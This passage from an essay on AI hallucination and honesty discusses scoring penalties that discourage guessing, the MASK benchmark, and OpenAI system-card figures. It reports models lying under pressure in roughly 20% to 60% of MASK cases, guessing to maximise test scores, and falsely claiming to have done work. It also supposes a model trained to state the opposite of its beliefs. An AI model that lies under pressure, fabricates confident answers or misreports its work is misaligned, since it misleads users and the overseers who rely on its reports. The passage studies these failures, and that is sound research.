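Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, blamed a more specific incentive in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of getting someone's birthday right therefore scores 0.2 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, so developers who want high scores will produce models that guess.

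A penalty for errors changes this. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and the chance of being right is p, then the average score for answering is:

p − c(1 − p)

With a penalty of 3 points, the guess about the birthday earns 0.2 − 3 × 0.8 = −2.2 on average, so the model does better to abstain. The table gives the average score for answering at other levels of confidence:

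| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In general, answering improves the expected score only if p is greater than c / (1 + c), so a penalty of 3 sets the threshold at 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state such a threshold in their instructions, so that a model can decide when to answer.

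OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, o4-mini would average about −2.0 points per question and the GPT-5 model about −0.6.

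Ackermann and Emanuilov object that incentives can't fix the cause of hallucination. They argue that a transformer never chooses between guessing and declining to answer, because it always has to output something. In their view, "I don't know" is only another pattern the model continues from its training, and it has no internal grounds for deciding when those words are appropriate.

"I don't know" is just another string of words, but it matters whether the model produces it for the questions it would otherwise get wrong. If the GPT-5 model could answer about as well as the other model but had abstained on half the questions at random, its share of correct answers should have fallen to about 12%. It was 22%, so the model seems to have abstained mostly where it would have been wrong. The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the result is hard to explain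 if models have no usable signal of their own unreliability.

Ackermann and Emanuilov's own remedy is a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks a model's claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if they fail. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests. The oracle is a good safeguard where someone has compiled the relevant facts, but its success doesn't show that incentives are useless where no such store exists.

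### Aiming at truth or only behaving well

If developers penalized errors, a model would probably make fewer of them, but it wouldn't necessarily aim at the truth. A student who loses marks for wrong answers will leave some questions blank, but if she cares only about her grade, she will go back to guessing when an exam has no penalty. A historian who cares when a letter was written will leave the date open if the evidence doesn't settle it, however anyone marks her work.

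Researchers could look for a similar difference in a model. They could train it with penalties on short factual questions, then ask it to write a speech for a woman's retirement party and press it to include the date she joined the company, which it hasn't been told. A model that learned only how to take tests might invent the date, while one with a more general disposition would leave a gap, or look the date up if it had access to the records.

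Even the second model might lack some of what Frankfurt thought the bullshitter lacks. If training kept a disposition because it led to accurate answers, then accuracy is plausibly part of the model's function, as it is part of a thermometer's. Anyone who thinks this is enough to aim at truth should say that better incentives can provide the aim. But Frankfurt was concerned with people who care whether they are right. The scoring formula doesn't require a model to care, so the new incentives could produce the behavior, and perhaps the function, without concern for the truth.

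They might not even produce all of the behavior. DeVilling imagines a model that gives 50 answers with 70% confidence and gets exactly 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it states every answer without hedging, so users can't tell that 30% are wrong. A penalty of 3 points per wrong answer would stop this model from answering, since it would score 35 − 3 × 15 = −10. But if its confidence and accuracy were both 80%, it would score 40 − 3 × 10 = 10 and lose no points for stating all 50 answers without hedging. Developers would have to reward words like "probably" separately.

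### Honesty under pressure

A model that gives a false answer may be ignorant or dishonest, and an ordinary test of accuracy can't distinguish the two. Richard Ren and colleagues designed the MASK benchmark (2025) to do so. For each of about 1,500 examples, they compare a model's answers in two settings:

1. They put the model under pressure to say something false. For instance, they make it an assistant to the publicity team of the Fyre Festival, a notorious fraud, and have someone ask whether customers were cheated.
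2. They ask about the same matter in neutral settings, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief.
3. They compare the answer under pressure with this belief to measure honesty.
4. They compare the belief with the facts to measure accuracy.

A model that wrongly believed the festival was genuine and said so under pressure would be honest but inaccurate, while one that called it a fraud in neutral settings but denied that it was one under pressure would be accurate but dishonest. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models of the time lied in roughly 20% to 60% of cases.

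These results don't fit the claim that models are simply indifferent to truth. If a model reliably gives the right answer until it has a reason not to, the truth has some effect on its output. But the results don't establish that the model is lying. A liar must intend the hearer to believe the lie, and the test measures only whether two answers differ. A model could produce that difference by continuing the text as a publicist would. It may then be like an actor, who isn't lying when he speaks his lines. The comparison is weaker for a deployed chatbot, because a customer who asks about a refund usually can't see the instructions that gave the chatbot its role and, unlike a theatre audience, hasn't agreed to a performance.

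Developers publish their own measurements of honesty in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, describes a test in which the company removed the images from questions about images. Its earlier o3 model gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. OpenAI also used an automated monitor to look for deception, such as claims to have done work that the model hadn't done, in conversations typical of ChatGPT's users. The monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from GPT-5 with reasoning. All these figures come from OpenAI, which sells the models.

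The measurements depend on different assumptions about belief. The missing-image test needs almost no such assumption, because an answer about an image that isn't there is unfounded whatever the model believes. The monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning, so it assumes that this reasoning is a fair guide to what the model took to be true. MASK assumes that a model has a belief if it answers consistently without pressure. A dispositionalist can accept this consistency as part of the evidence for belief. For someone who thinks that models have no beliefs, MASK is still useful as a measure of how far pressure shifts their answers.

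The assumption can also fail for models that do have beliefs. If one of Cooney's models, trained to say the opposite of what it believed, also did so in neutral settings, MASK would record its false answers as its beliefs. If the model then repeated those answers under pressure, MASK would classify it as honest but badly informed.
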